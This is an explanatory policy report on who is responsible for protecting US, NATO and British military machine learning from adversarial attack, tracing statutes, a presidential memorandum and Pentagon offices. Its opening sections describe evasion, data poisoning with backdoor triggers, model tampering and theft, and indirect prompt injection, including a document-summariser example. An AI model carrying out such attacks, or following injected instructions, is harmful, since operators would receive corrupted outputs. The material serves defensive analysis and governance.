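# Who is responsible for protecting military machine learning against adversarial attack and deception

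## What adversarial attacks on military machine learning are, and why responsibility for them is unclear

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it, or plan to, to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort sonar returns, predict which spare parts a fleet will need and summarise intelligence reports. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system fail, mislead its users or reveal information it holds. The attacker may paint a decoy, slip false examples into the training data, alter the finished model or hide an instruction in a document that a language model will read. Deception here means an enemy deceiving a system or the people who rely on it, not a system deceiving its own operators.

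Armies employ people to plan for deception, defend networks, test equipment and buy software. An attack on a machine learning system concerns all of these people but doesn't fall neatly within any one job. Responsibility is unclear mostly because of how the attacks work.

### Five kinds of attack

The usual reference for the vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. The latest final edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). In November 2026 NIST issued a draft successor (Hamin, 2026), which concentrates on agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through other software. The draft is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The 2025 edition is voluntary guidance, and its terms bind a supplier or programme office only if a contract or directive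 adopts them.

Adversarial attacks on military machine learning are still largely hypothetical. Researchers have tried them in simulation and in controlled physical tests, but the *SABER* programme page of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes them as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings.

Evasion means changing the input to a trained system, without altering the system itself, so that it gives a wrong output. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have used printed spectacle frames to make face recognition mistake one person for another. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, a 2019 War on the Rocks article, describes a fictional military case. Enemy forces trick a tank brigade's vision system into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the brigade shoots at its own side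 and loses six soldiers. The story is based on a real friendly-fire incident, but the tanks involved had no such system.

An evader can attack a model without seeing inside it. Some methods require only submitting inputs and reading the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need under 1,000 queries. An evader who can't query the model can train a substitute, develop the attack on that, and then try it on the real target. This can work because different models often make the same mistakes.

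Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to find. The attacker plants training examples that carry both a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and a wrong label, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. In one experiment on face recognition, the triggers were sunglasses and earrings. If a vehicle recogniser learned partly from public images, planted pictures could teach it to label any truck with a certain marking as civilian while still recognising every other truck correctly.

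In model tampering, which Vassilev and colleagues class as model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters or code rather than the data. Suppose someone at a subcontractor altered a sonar classifier before delivery. The flaw might remain even if the navy that bought the classifier retrained it on its own clean recordings, since researchers have built backdoors that survive retraining of a model's last few layers.

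Model theft, or model extraction, gives an attacker information about the model. An enemy who captured a drone could feed pictures to its image recogniser, use the outputs to build a rough working copy, and practise evading the copy in private. The theft causes no immediate failure, but the enemy could later use what they learned to evade other drones of the same type.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect prompt injection, and they list blocked service, wrong outputs, leaked information and compromise of connected resources among its effects. A military example would be a tool that summarises captured documents, one of which contains a line telling the model to leave out a particular unit. The analyst would then receive a fluent summary that omits the unit.

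### Natural change and an opponent who adapts

Systems also fail with no attacker present, such as when snow falls, the unit moves from desert to forest, or dust covers a lens. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their taxonomy. This distinction matters when assigning duties, because a contract that asks for a "robust" system may produce one that withstands snow but not an attack.

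A little notation makes the difference exact. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer and $L$ for the cost of a wrong one. A trial in varied weather and terrain estimates the average cost over the conditions that the testers sampled:

$$E\,[\,L(f(x), y)\,]$$

Adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail, concerns a different quantity:

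$$E\,[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)\,]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the opponent can make. The average over conditions remains, but for each input the opponent now picks the worst change available. For example, a recogniser might miss two vehicles in a hundred in fog, without anyone choosing which two. An opponent who learns what those two had in common can try to make all hundred look that way.

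The result then depends on $\Delta$, the set of changes the enemy is assumed to be able to make. A model that withstands tiny changes to pixels may still be fooled by painted canvas. Somebody has to decide what the enemy can plausibly do, and somebody has to search that set for changes that make the model fail. The first task takes knowledge of the enemy and the second takes knowledge of the model, and few offices have both.

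Attackers can also study a defence before designing an attack against it. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that stronger attacks later defeated. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another team defeated 13 defences by tailoring an attack to each. Three approaches have held up better. Adversarial training adds attacked examples, correctly labelled, to the training data. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. Formal verification tries to prove that no change within some limit can alter the output. The first two usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and verification requires a great deal of computation on large networks. Protecting a system therefore means deciding how much everyday performance to give up. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of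 risk because it depends so heavily on the use. The organisation that fields the system has to make that decision, and it still has to settle who inside it does so.

The decision also has to be revisited over time. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof means that a language model used in a headquarters cannot be certified as permanently secure. It does not apply to a drone's camera, because it concerns prompts and the rules that constrain an AI system's answers.

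### Why the duty has no natural owner

A painted decoy can fool a recogniser without anyone logging in, changing a file or causing unusual network traffic. Cyber defenders seem the obvious choice to protect against such attacks, but they watch for those events and would notice nothing unusual. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction when they leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity and limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. That is a sensible way to divide a literature, but in a headquarters it gives the cyber staff a fair reason to regard a fooled recogniser as someone else's responsibility.

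Even an attack that arrives over a network may go unnoticed. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection or changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. This was the judgement of a mostly civilian group, and nobody measured how often such monitoring misses attacks. But the reasoning applies equally to a military network, because in a prompt injection the hostile instruction is ordinary text in a document that the system was supposed to read.

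The operator is closest to the system when it fails, but by then the poisoning may be years old. The bad examples may have entered the training data when a contractor first gathered images, long before the unit received the system. A model with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears, so an operator who has watched it perform well for months has learned nothing about the trigger. Some systems, however, keep retraining on data from the field, and researchers have shown that an attacker can poison detectors for industrial control systems by that route. In such cases, the operators unknowingly supply the poisoned data.

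An intelligence staff knows the enemy's habits and is used to counter-deception, the military task of recognising and defeating an enemy's attempts to mislead. It may well suspect that there are too many launchers in one valley, but it does not know how the model fails. A change that flips the model's answer can be invisible to a person, so an analyst's skill at spotting fakes is a poor guide to what will fool the model. The engineers who built the model know more about its weak points but far less about the enemy, and War on the Rocks points out that even they cannot be sure what a system has learned.

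A model that flags uncertain outputs can help people detect attacks, but it produces no flag when it is confidently wrong, and many of its flags may have other causes. In one civilian case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples, about one in 46. Most of the uncertainty had some other cause. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than sophisticated optimisation. Somebody with enough time and skill therefore has to examine the flagged samples.

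### Four things "responsible" can mean

Officials asked who is responsible for a deceived drone may name different offices and all be correct, because "responsible" can refer to at least four arrangements.

A mandate is a law, directive or order that gives a named body a task. Authority to act is the power to change what happens by withholding payment, refusing approval or taking a system out of use. Doing the work means checking the data, running test attacks or watching the outputs. Being accountable means being the one person or body that answers for the result, whoever did the work.

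These four kinds of responsibility can each fall to a different party. Suppose a central office has a mandate to protect military AI and publishes good guidance, but cannot ground a single aircraft. The squadron commander can ground them all but has no instrument for detecting when she should. A contractor does the testing, and its obligation ends when it hands over the report. If the recognition system then mistakes decoys for launchers, an inquiry could find that everyone did their job and nobody is accountable for the outcome. A document that describes an office only as "responsible for AI security" does not specify which of the four kinds it has.

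An early American case shows the difference between being assigned to protect military machine learning and actually doing the work. The Pentagon set up its Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team in April 2017 to apply machine learning to the large amounts of data it collects. Two years later, a War on the Rocks article complained that the team had no explicit mandate to find ways to detect and counter attempts to deceive the technology. The article was arguing for a policy, and the lack of an explicit mandate does not prove that nobody did the work. The article itself credits DARPA, the defence laboratories and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with first steps. But work that no mandate requires will stop when interest or funding runs out.

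### Where the duties fall

Responsibility is divided further over the life of a system. Six stages cover most of that life, and at each one a person who does the job properly can still miss something.

| Stage | What somebody has to do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Name who must protect which systems, and against what | Attacks that the drafters did not think of |
| Procurement | Write security demands into the contract and ask where data and models came from | Tampering further down the supply chain |
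| Testing | Measure performance under attack as well as in bad weather | Triggers and tricks that the testers did not try |
| Approval | Accept the remaining risk, or refuse it | Risks missing from the file |
| Use | Watch inputs, outputs and the enemy's behaviour | Confident wrong answers |
| Incident response | Report, suspend, keep the evidence and investigate | Deception that looks like ordinary error |

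The system owner, the office that acquires and maintains the system and holds its budget, is mainly responsible for procurement. Testers may include a red team, which attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. An authorising official accepts the remaining security risk and approves the system for operation.

American documents on these duties sometimes use different names for the same organization. The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since 2025, including in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The order keeps the existing legal definition and lets older documents stand, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald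 Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. By October, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, was calling its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center in a release (NSA, 2026).

Defending against each of these attacks involves people at more than one stage. Poisoning and tampering mostly happen before approval but do their damage in use, so the person best placed to prevent them is rarely the person who will notice them. An investigator tracing the source of a training image depends on a record that a procurement officer may not have requested years earlier. Evasion happens only in use, but the operator's chance of catching it depends on what the testers learned about the model and whether anyone told the operator.

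These problems also affect incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting its incident guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants in the agency's workshop also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. The split makes sense once the cause is known. But when a recogniser mistakes something else for a launcher, the unit at first knows only that it was wrong. Somebody has to be in charge of the case before anyone can say whether an enemy caused the error.

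## Who sets the rules in the United States

American rules on the security of military AI come in layers. Congress passes a statute, the president adds a memorandum, the Secretary of Defense turns both into directives and instructions, and offices below him apply these to individual programmes. Tracing a duty means checking, from the top layer down, which official each text names, which systems it covers, and what that official can do when a system falls short. For example, several texts relate to the risk that an enemy will fool an army drone's software for picking out missile launchers, but it is hard to trace any of them to one person who answers for the result.

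### What Congress ordered in Section 1512

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and its Title XV deals with cyberspace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the title has one subtitle for cybersecurity and another for AI, so anyone looking for security duties has to read both.

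Section 1512 contains the broadest of them. Its full text is in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the "cybersecurity and associated governance" of AI and machine learning. The policy covers models "used in national defense applications", which include both the drone's recogniser and a chatbot in a headquarters.

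The policy must cover threats specific to machine learning, security measures throughout a system's life, the use of industry frameworks, and staff training. It must also set standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring. The requirement to cover a system's whole life may be the most useful, because a policy that began at delivery would miss training data poisoned years earlier.

The Secretary is the only official Congress named. He must consult "other appropriate Federal agencies", but he can choose which of his own offices writes the policy, enforces it and answers for it. Section 1512 creates a mandate and leaves the other kinds of responsibility open. It gives nobody a new power to stop a programme, provides no money and sets no penalty for missing the date. An official who wants to know who must protect the drone has to obtain the policy and see whom the Secretary picked.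 Congress did not require him to publish it, so someone outside the department may need to ask for it by section number.

Congress also ordered a review of the department's existing practice, with a report due to the two Armed Services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against threats specific to AI, assess whether commercial tools that guard AI systems while they run would suit the department, and list any further authority, money or legislation that the Secretary needs. The list of gaps would help a programme office check whether someone higher up has already dealt with a problem. Here too, Congress said nothing about publishing the report.

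A neighbouring provision, Section 1513, calls for a security framework for the department's AI, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The provision matters mainly for contracts.

### Whether the statute covers decoys

Congress listed seven threats that the policy must address: model serialization attacks, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. A serialization attack hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads the file. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a language model's restrictions. The list omits two familiar attacks, the poisoning of training data and evasion. Evasion is the more obvious worry for the drone, because painted canvas in a field is enough to deceive it.

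The statute can still reasonably be read to cover both poisoned data and patterns that fool a recogniser. Its list begins with "including", so it is not exhaustive. The standards for testing and monitoring must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Poisoned data fits "corruption", and a pattern on a truck that exploits a flaw in the recogniser manipulates its output without authorisation. Congress also wanted staff to learn about vulnerabilities "specific to artificial intelligence and machine learning", which include a recogniser's susceptibility to a certain pattern.

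However, the section is about cybersecurity, and every threat on the list works through data, files or software. Lawyers commonly read general words in light of the specific ones around them. "Unauthorized" usually describes someone who gets into a system without permission, but a soldier who paints his own truck has not touched the American system. And an inflatable launcher realistic enough to fool a human analyst doesn't exploit anything specific to machine learning.

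The statute very likely covers data poisoning and probably does not cover an ordinary decoy. Whether it covers a pattern designed against a particular model is arguable. A court may never settle these questions, because the section governs what the Secretary must put in a policy, and it is not obvious who would sue him over an omission. In practice, the people who draft the policy will settle them. If they want decoys covered, they should name them, because a cyber office could reasonably argue that "unauthorized manipulation" does not include decoys.

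### The president's memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a second set of orders, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Department of Defense. Five of its dated orders matter for protecting military AI.

| Clause | Who must act | Date | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Secretary of Defense | 3 September 2026 | An update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
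| 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting rules |
| 4(c) | Secretaries of Defense and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, and NSA Director through the AI Security Center | 3 October 2026 | Partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI |
| 5(e) | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA Director | 3 October 2026 | A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices |
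| 5(f) | Secretary of Defense through the NSA Director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing and validating AI |

Clause 2(c), on assurance, comes closest to a general duty to protect. The national security agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade "an AI system that our men and women depend on", or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Read literally, this covers the decoy, because an enemy who can reliably fool the drone can degrade it. That reading also makes the duty impossible to satisfy, given how often stronger attacks have beaten published defences. The duty falls on the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the department, the intelligence agencies and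 others, and no single official has to answer for it.

The definitions make the duty weaker than it first looks. In the memorandum, "robustness" means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. The definition doesn't mention an opponent, so good results in snow and dust could satisfy it. An official who cites clause 2(c) in a contract should add "under deliberate attack" or similar words.

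Clause 2(d), under the heading "Accountability", makes commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. The technical demands are in the clause before, so clause 2(d) does not make commanders answerable for a deceived system. They may well have a duty to guard against enemy decoys, but it has to come from outside this clause.

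Clause 5(e) assigns one strategy to three owners, who must coordinate with three other departments and then submit the text to four White House officials for review. This can produce a sound common baseline, but it also gives each owner a reason to wait for the others, and the clause names no lead. Clause 5(f) is simpler for the military because the Secretary must work through the NSA Director. If they do the job well, testers across the department will at least measure the same things. But Trump did not require programmes to pass tests based on these methods before fielding a system, or say who should reject a system that failed.

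The partnerships in clause 4(c) are meant to protect the country's most advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks", a form of model theft. The agencies and companies may share intelligence on threats, attack each other's models in joint red-team exercises and vet staff. These measures help the companies that build large language models, and therefore the headquarters that use those models. They do little directly to protect a small vision model on a drone, perhaps built by a subcontractor unknown to the partners.

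Clause 4(f) also requires the agencies to start sharing data and models with each other. Sharing saves work, but a model with a backdoor would reach many users at once, and the clause doesn't assign anyone to check what the agencies share.

The memorandum's strongest power is over suppliers. Clause 3(b) directs the Secretary to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in Section 2. The clause also covers subcontractors, and agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company that kept delivering tampered models could in principle lose its contracts, but this would not protect the unit that received the first one.

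The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance. The definition expressly includes adversarial attacks, so it would cover the fooled drone. But no order in the public text uses the term, so the definition doesn't require anyone to do these things. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which may contain such a requirement.

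### What became of the old rules and the new deadlines

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's order on the same subject, and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting careful governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Programme offices may have security plans that cite the old guidance, which is no longer in force, and someone needs to find the replacement. For national security systems, the replacement is the policy under clause 3(c). Agencies must also bring their own rules into line with the new memorandum and review them every year.

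The update of the weapons directive was the most closely watched of the September items. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described this "relatively obscure" document as central to an argument in Washington over AI and bombing. By early December there was no credible public report that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had issued a new version. An unannounced revision is possible, so a programme office should ask which edition applies to its weapon and record that edition's date in its own documents.

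It is harder to tell from outside whether the October deadlines were met. Clauses 5(e) and 5(f) required officials to send their work to the White House for review before publication. The test methods are to be published only "where appropriate", and parts may be classified. The officials could therefore have met the deadlines in full without publishing anything. A tester with the right clearance should ask the NSA for the methods directly.

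### What Directive 3000.09 assigns for weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. It is narrower than Section 1512 or NSPM-11 but more explicit about enemy deception.

The 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists when it came out, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive is meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The possible causes it lists include malfunctions, software errors, enemy cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys. So if the drone carries a missile and picks its own targets, the official responsible for the weapon cannot easily argue that the rules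 don't cover a painted decoy.

Part of the duty falls on the people who use the weapon. The 2023 version of the directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires commanders and operators to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to the department's own report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Designers must leave them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes from the Congressional Research Service. A commander's duty regarding decoys can plausibly come from these requirements, but how much it demands depends on what she knows. If nobody has told her that a certain pattern defeats the recogniser, she can take every appropriate care and still attack the wrong thing.

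The 2023 revision also added a senior oversight group and clarified what the offices do, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The main gap in the directive is its scope, which is limited to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If the drone only films, and its software only marks launchers on an analyst's screen, it may not count as a weapon under the directive, even if a crew elsewhere fires on the basis of those marks. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A House bill would order the department to extend its policies to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to the summary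 in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a print of May 2026. That would cover the filming drone. Until a similar requirement takes effect, the drone's protection depends mostly on the general policy under Section 1512, whose wording on manipulation is unclear.

### The offices and how they overlap

Below the Secretary, at least seven bodies have or may soon have a part in protecting the drone.

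| Body | Power | Limit | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Information Officer | Issues binding rules on software and its security | Enemy action outside the network is not its usual business | Cyber policy office; Chief Digital and AI Office |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Guides the department's use of AI | Few staff for the task, and guidance that rests on a memo | Chief Information Officer; Section 1533 team |
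| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office | Its proposed check on the services' research budgets is not law | Everyone who funds research |
| NSA, with its AI Security Center | Sets test methods and shares in the security strategy | NSPM-11 gives it no say over fielding | Testers; intelligence agencies |
| Section 1533 team | Works out how to assess AI models | An assessment does not stop a programme | Chief Digital and AI Office; NSA |
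| Portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Manages the buying of drones | Covers unmanned systems only | The services; Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (proposed) | Would lead on drones across the forces | Needs legislation for its full powers | Portfolio manager; the services |

The Chief Information Officer's instruction on AI-assisted software development is the clearest example of a duty that falls on particular people. Kirsten Davies, who holds the post, approved it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes its terms. Developers who use AI to write code remain fully accountable for its security. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they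 used to produce or test software. For proprietary work, they may use only AI services that meet the department's AI security guide and have passed its formal approval process.

This is a good pattern for assigning responsibility because it identifies a group of people, specifies what they answer for and requires them to keep evidence. But it concerns AI as a tool for writing software. It would help an investigator find out where the drone's code came from, though it wouldn't help with a decoy. It does show that written security requirements for AI were in force at the department by September, whatever the state of the policy under Section 1512.

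Davies also has a rival for part of the job. Matishak, who covers cybersecurity for The Record, reports rising tension between the Chief Information Officer and the assistant secretary for cyber policy over who is ultimately responsible for digital operations, especially offensive ones. The dispute also matters for defending AI, because both offices could reasonably claim to set policy on attacks against it, and a programme office that gets two sets of rules will probably follow the easier one.

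The Chief Digital and AI Office seems the natural body to handle the whole problem, but its Responsible AI Division is short of staff and its guidance is weak. The office now sits under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to hire during the reorganisation. The division's six tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the auditors' review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo is "not a department instruction". A programme manager who ignored the tenets would go against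 a clear signal from the department but would not break a rule of the kind that Davies issues.

The Under Secretary has some control because that office is below him, and he may gain more. The same House bill would require the services to send him their proposed budgets for basic research, applied research and advanced technology, and he would certify whether each was adequate. In principle, he could then object to a budget that included no money for defences against adversarial attack. This power would cover only research, so it would not let him add money for testing a drone that a service had already bought.

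Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act provides for a team to assess AI models. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the act's main requirements include a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses and guidelines for buying future ones. Covering existing models could be very useful, because most duties in this field apply to future purchases, while drones in service today use models trained years ago. The same act creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, in which senior officials will work out policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI. The team, the committee, the NSA and the Chief Digital and AI Office therefore all have some claim to decide how the department evaluates a model.

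The NSA has the deepest technical knowledge of attack and defence. In clauses 5(e) and 4(f) of NSPM-11, its director acts as National Manager, with responsibilities for the security of national security systems across the government. He can therefore influence what counts as a secure system where the Chief Information Officer has no authority, such as in the intelligence agencies. But the NSA does not buy the army's drones or command the units that fly them, so it depends on others to act on what it learns.

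The newest office probably has the most practical leverage over drones. In an order reported on 2 July 2026, Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*) for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A manager who buys a whole class of equipment can put the same security requirements into every contract and compare suppliers' responses. If this manager required each supplier to document its training data, most of the drone fleet would have such records within a few years. But the services' own programme offices still exist, and each will want to know whether it remains the system owner.

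Less than three months later, on 30 September, Hegseth announced a new military command for the same machines. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo that sets out the next steps and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A team called Project Agincourt is building the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit and reports directly to Hegseth. The plan is to consult Congress on special acquisition powers by 31 December 2026, send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

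A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. West and his deputy wrote that if no legislation comes, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests this may be necessary. The command could therefore start with delegated powers that the Secretary could withdraw and that other offices may believe they still hold. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", but it does not mention protecting those systems from deception. Large numbers of cheap drones are a tempting target because a trick that fools their shared recogniser works on all of them. The duty to protect them should be written into the command's founding documents before October 2027.

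### Proposals to put one official in charge

At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained that the department has plenty of principals but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reports. The fiscal 2027 bills contain two different remedies.

The House remedy is Section 1502 of its bill. The May print would require the Secretary to review who does what in cybersecurity, information technology, network defence and defensive cyber operations. He would have to make "one official" accountable for the cybersecurity of the department's information networks. The review would cover the Chief Information Officer, the cyber policy office, the Secretary's principal cyber adviser, Cyber Command and the Cyber Defense Command. He could move staff and functions between them after giving the committees 15 days' notice, but could not override duties that a law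 assigns to a particular office. He would have to report within 90 days and finish the changes within a year.

The House remedy has a serious weakness for military machine learning because the accountable official would answer for "information networks". A vision model on board a drone may never connect to a network in flight, and a decoy can fool the model without attacking a network. The list also omits the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the NSA, although the Secretary may add any office. The bill could therefore make clear who protects the networks while leaving it unclear who protects the drone's model.

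The Secretary's report would also have to map each office's responsibilities and authorities before and after the changes, and mark which ones the law requires that office to have. This smaller requirement could be worth more, because if he added the AI offices to the review, officials would have an authoritative version of the table above, which they now lack.

Senators went further with a draft, described by Matishak, that would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks. This official would serve as both Chief Information Officer and the Secretary's principal cyber adviser. The change would take effect after two years. Merging the two jobs would end one rivalry, but it would not by itself make decoys part of the new official's duties, for the same reason that the House version does not.

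Neither remedy had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, and Matishak reports that the passed version still calls for a "review and realignment". The Senate committee's bill stalled over spending and the conflict with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that staff began merging the two texts in September and that neither chamber was likely to vote before December. The outlook describes a final act as likely, but only after negotiators cut or change many House provisions, so it is too early to plan around the single accountable official.

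The House bill's Sections 1512 and 1513 are separate from the sections with the same numbers in the fiscal 2026 act, although the bill's Section 1512 would have to fit with both of the older ones. A citation of "Section 1512" without a year could therefore refer to either the act's binding duty to secure AI or the bill's proposal to deploy it faster.

### Whether the push for speed weakens these duties

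In January 2026 the Pentagon declared in a memo that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reports. Around the same time, it adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Critics think such pressure leaves less room for protection.

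The administration argues that delay is dangerous. In NSPM-11, Trump blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that kept good technology from the troops and made the forces dependent on single vendors while competitors pressed ahead. He also promises rigorous oversight at the faster pace, and clause 2(c) requires testing and security for every system. The department has moved quickly, and by May it had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

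Much of the criticism is about matters other than adversarial attack. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That may be right, but it does not show that the drone is easier to fool. The department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was likewise about what the military may do with a model. AP reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. It also reports that Hegseth insisted on any lawful use and tried to label the company a supply chain risk, and that the company sued.

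Still, "any lawful use" affects security. A supplier may know that its model has never been exposed to a determined attacker in a certain role, but if the contract gives the supplier no say over roles, it can only warn the department. The department must then decide alone whether to use the model in that role, and it needs people who can make that judgement.

There is also pressure to move quickly. The House bill would have the Chief Digital and AI Office aim to put new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, and the same provision would require adversarial testing and a supply chain check. Thirty days may be enough to try known prompt injections on a language model, but it is very little time to look for a backdoor.

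None of these policies cancels a security duty. Section 1512 is a statute, so a departmental memo cannot repeal it. Speed could still leave too few people with too little time to carry out the duty, though the evidence for this is mixed. The Responsible AI Division was short of staff despite being authorised to hire since 2023, and the council that coordinates its work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Both problems began before the January memo, so the memo cannot have caused them, but it gives the same few people more systems to look after. The auditors argued that filling the posts would help the department adopt AI faster, and the department agreed with their recommendations.

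## How Britain, NATO and other militaries assign the duty

The drone that films the ground and marks missile launchers for an analyst may not count as a weapon under the American rules, and it is a fair test of other militaries' rules too. The rules differ mainly in which body they name, whether they mention adversarial attack, whether they require anyone to look for an attack while the system is in use, and whether the named body can stop the system.

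This section relies on what ministries choose to publish. Armed forces keep many orders on weapons and intelligence secret, so a classified document may assign the duty even where no public one does.

### What the British directive demands

Britain publishes unusually detailed rules in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a policy document that applies across the whole Ministry of Defence. The binding part is a directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers every defence project that includes AI, apart from low-risk items such as predictive text on a phone. The ministry's first example is software that recognises objects in surveillance, so the drone is covered whether or not it is classed as a weapon. If the drone was in service before the directive, its owners should bring it into line as far as possible and assess the risk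 where they can't.

The ministry uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Project teams must analyse reasonable threats to the system in its intended setting, guard against them, and tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains. They should also design the system to leave an attacker few openings.

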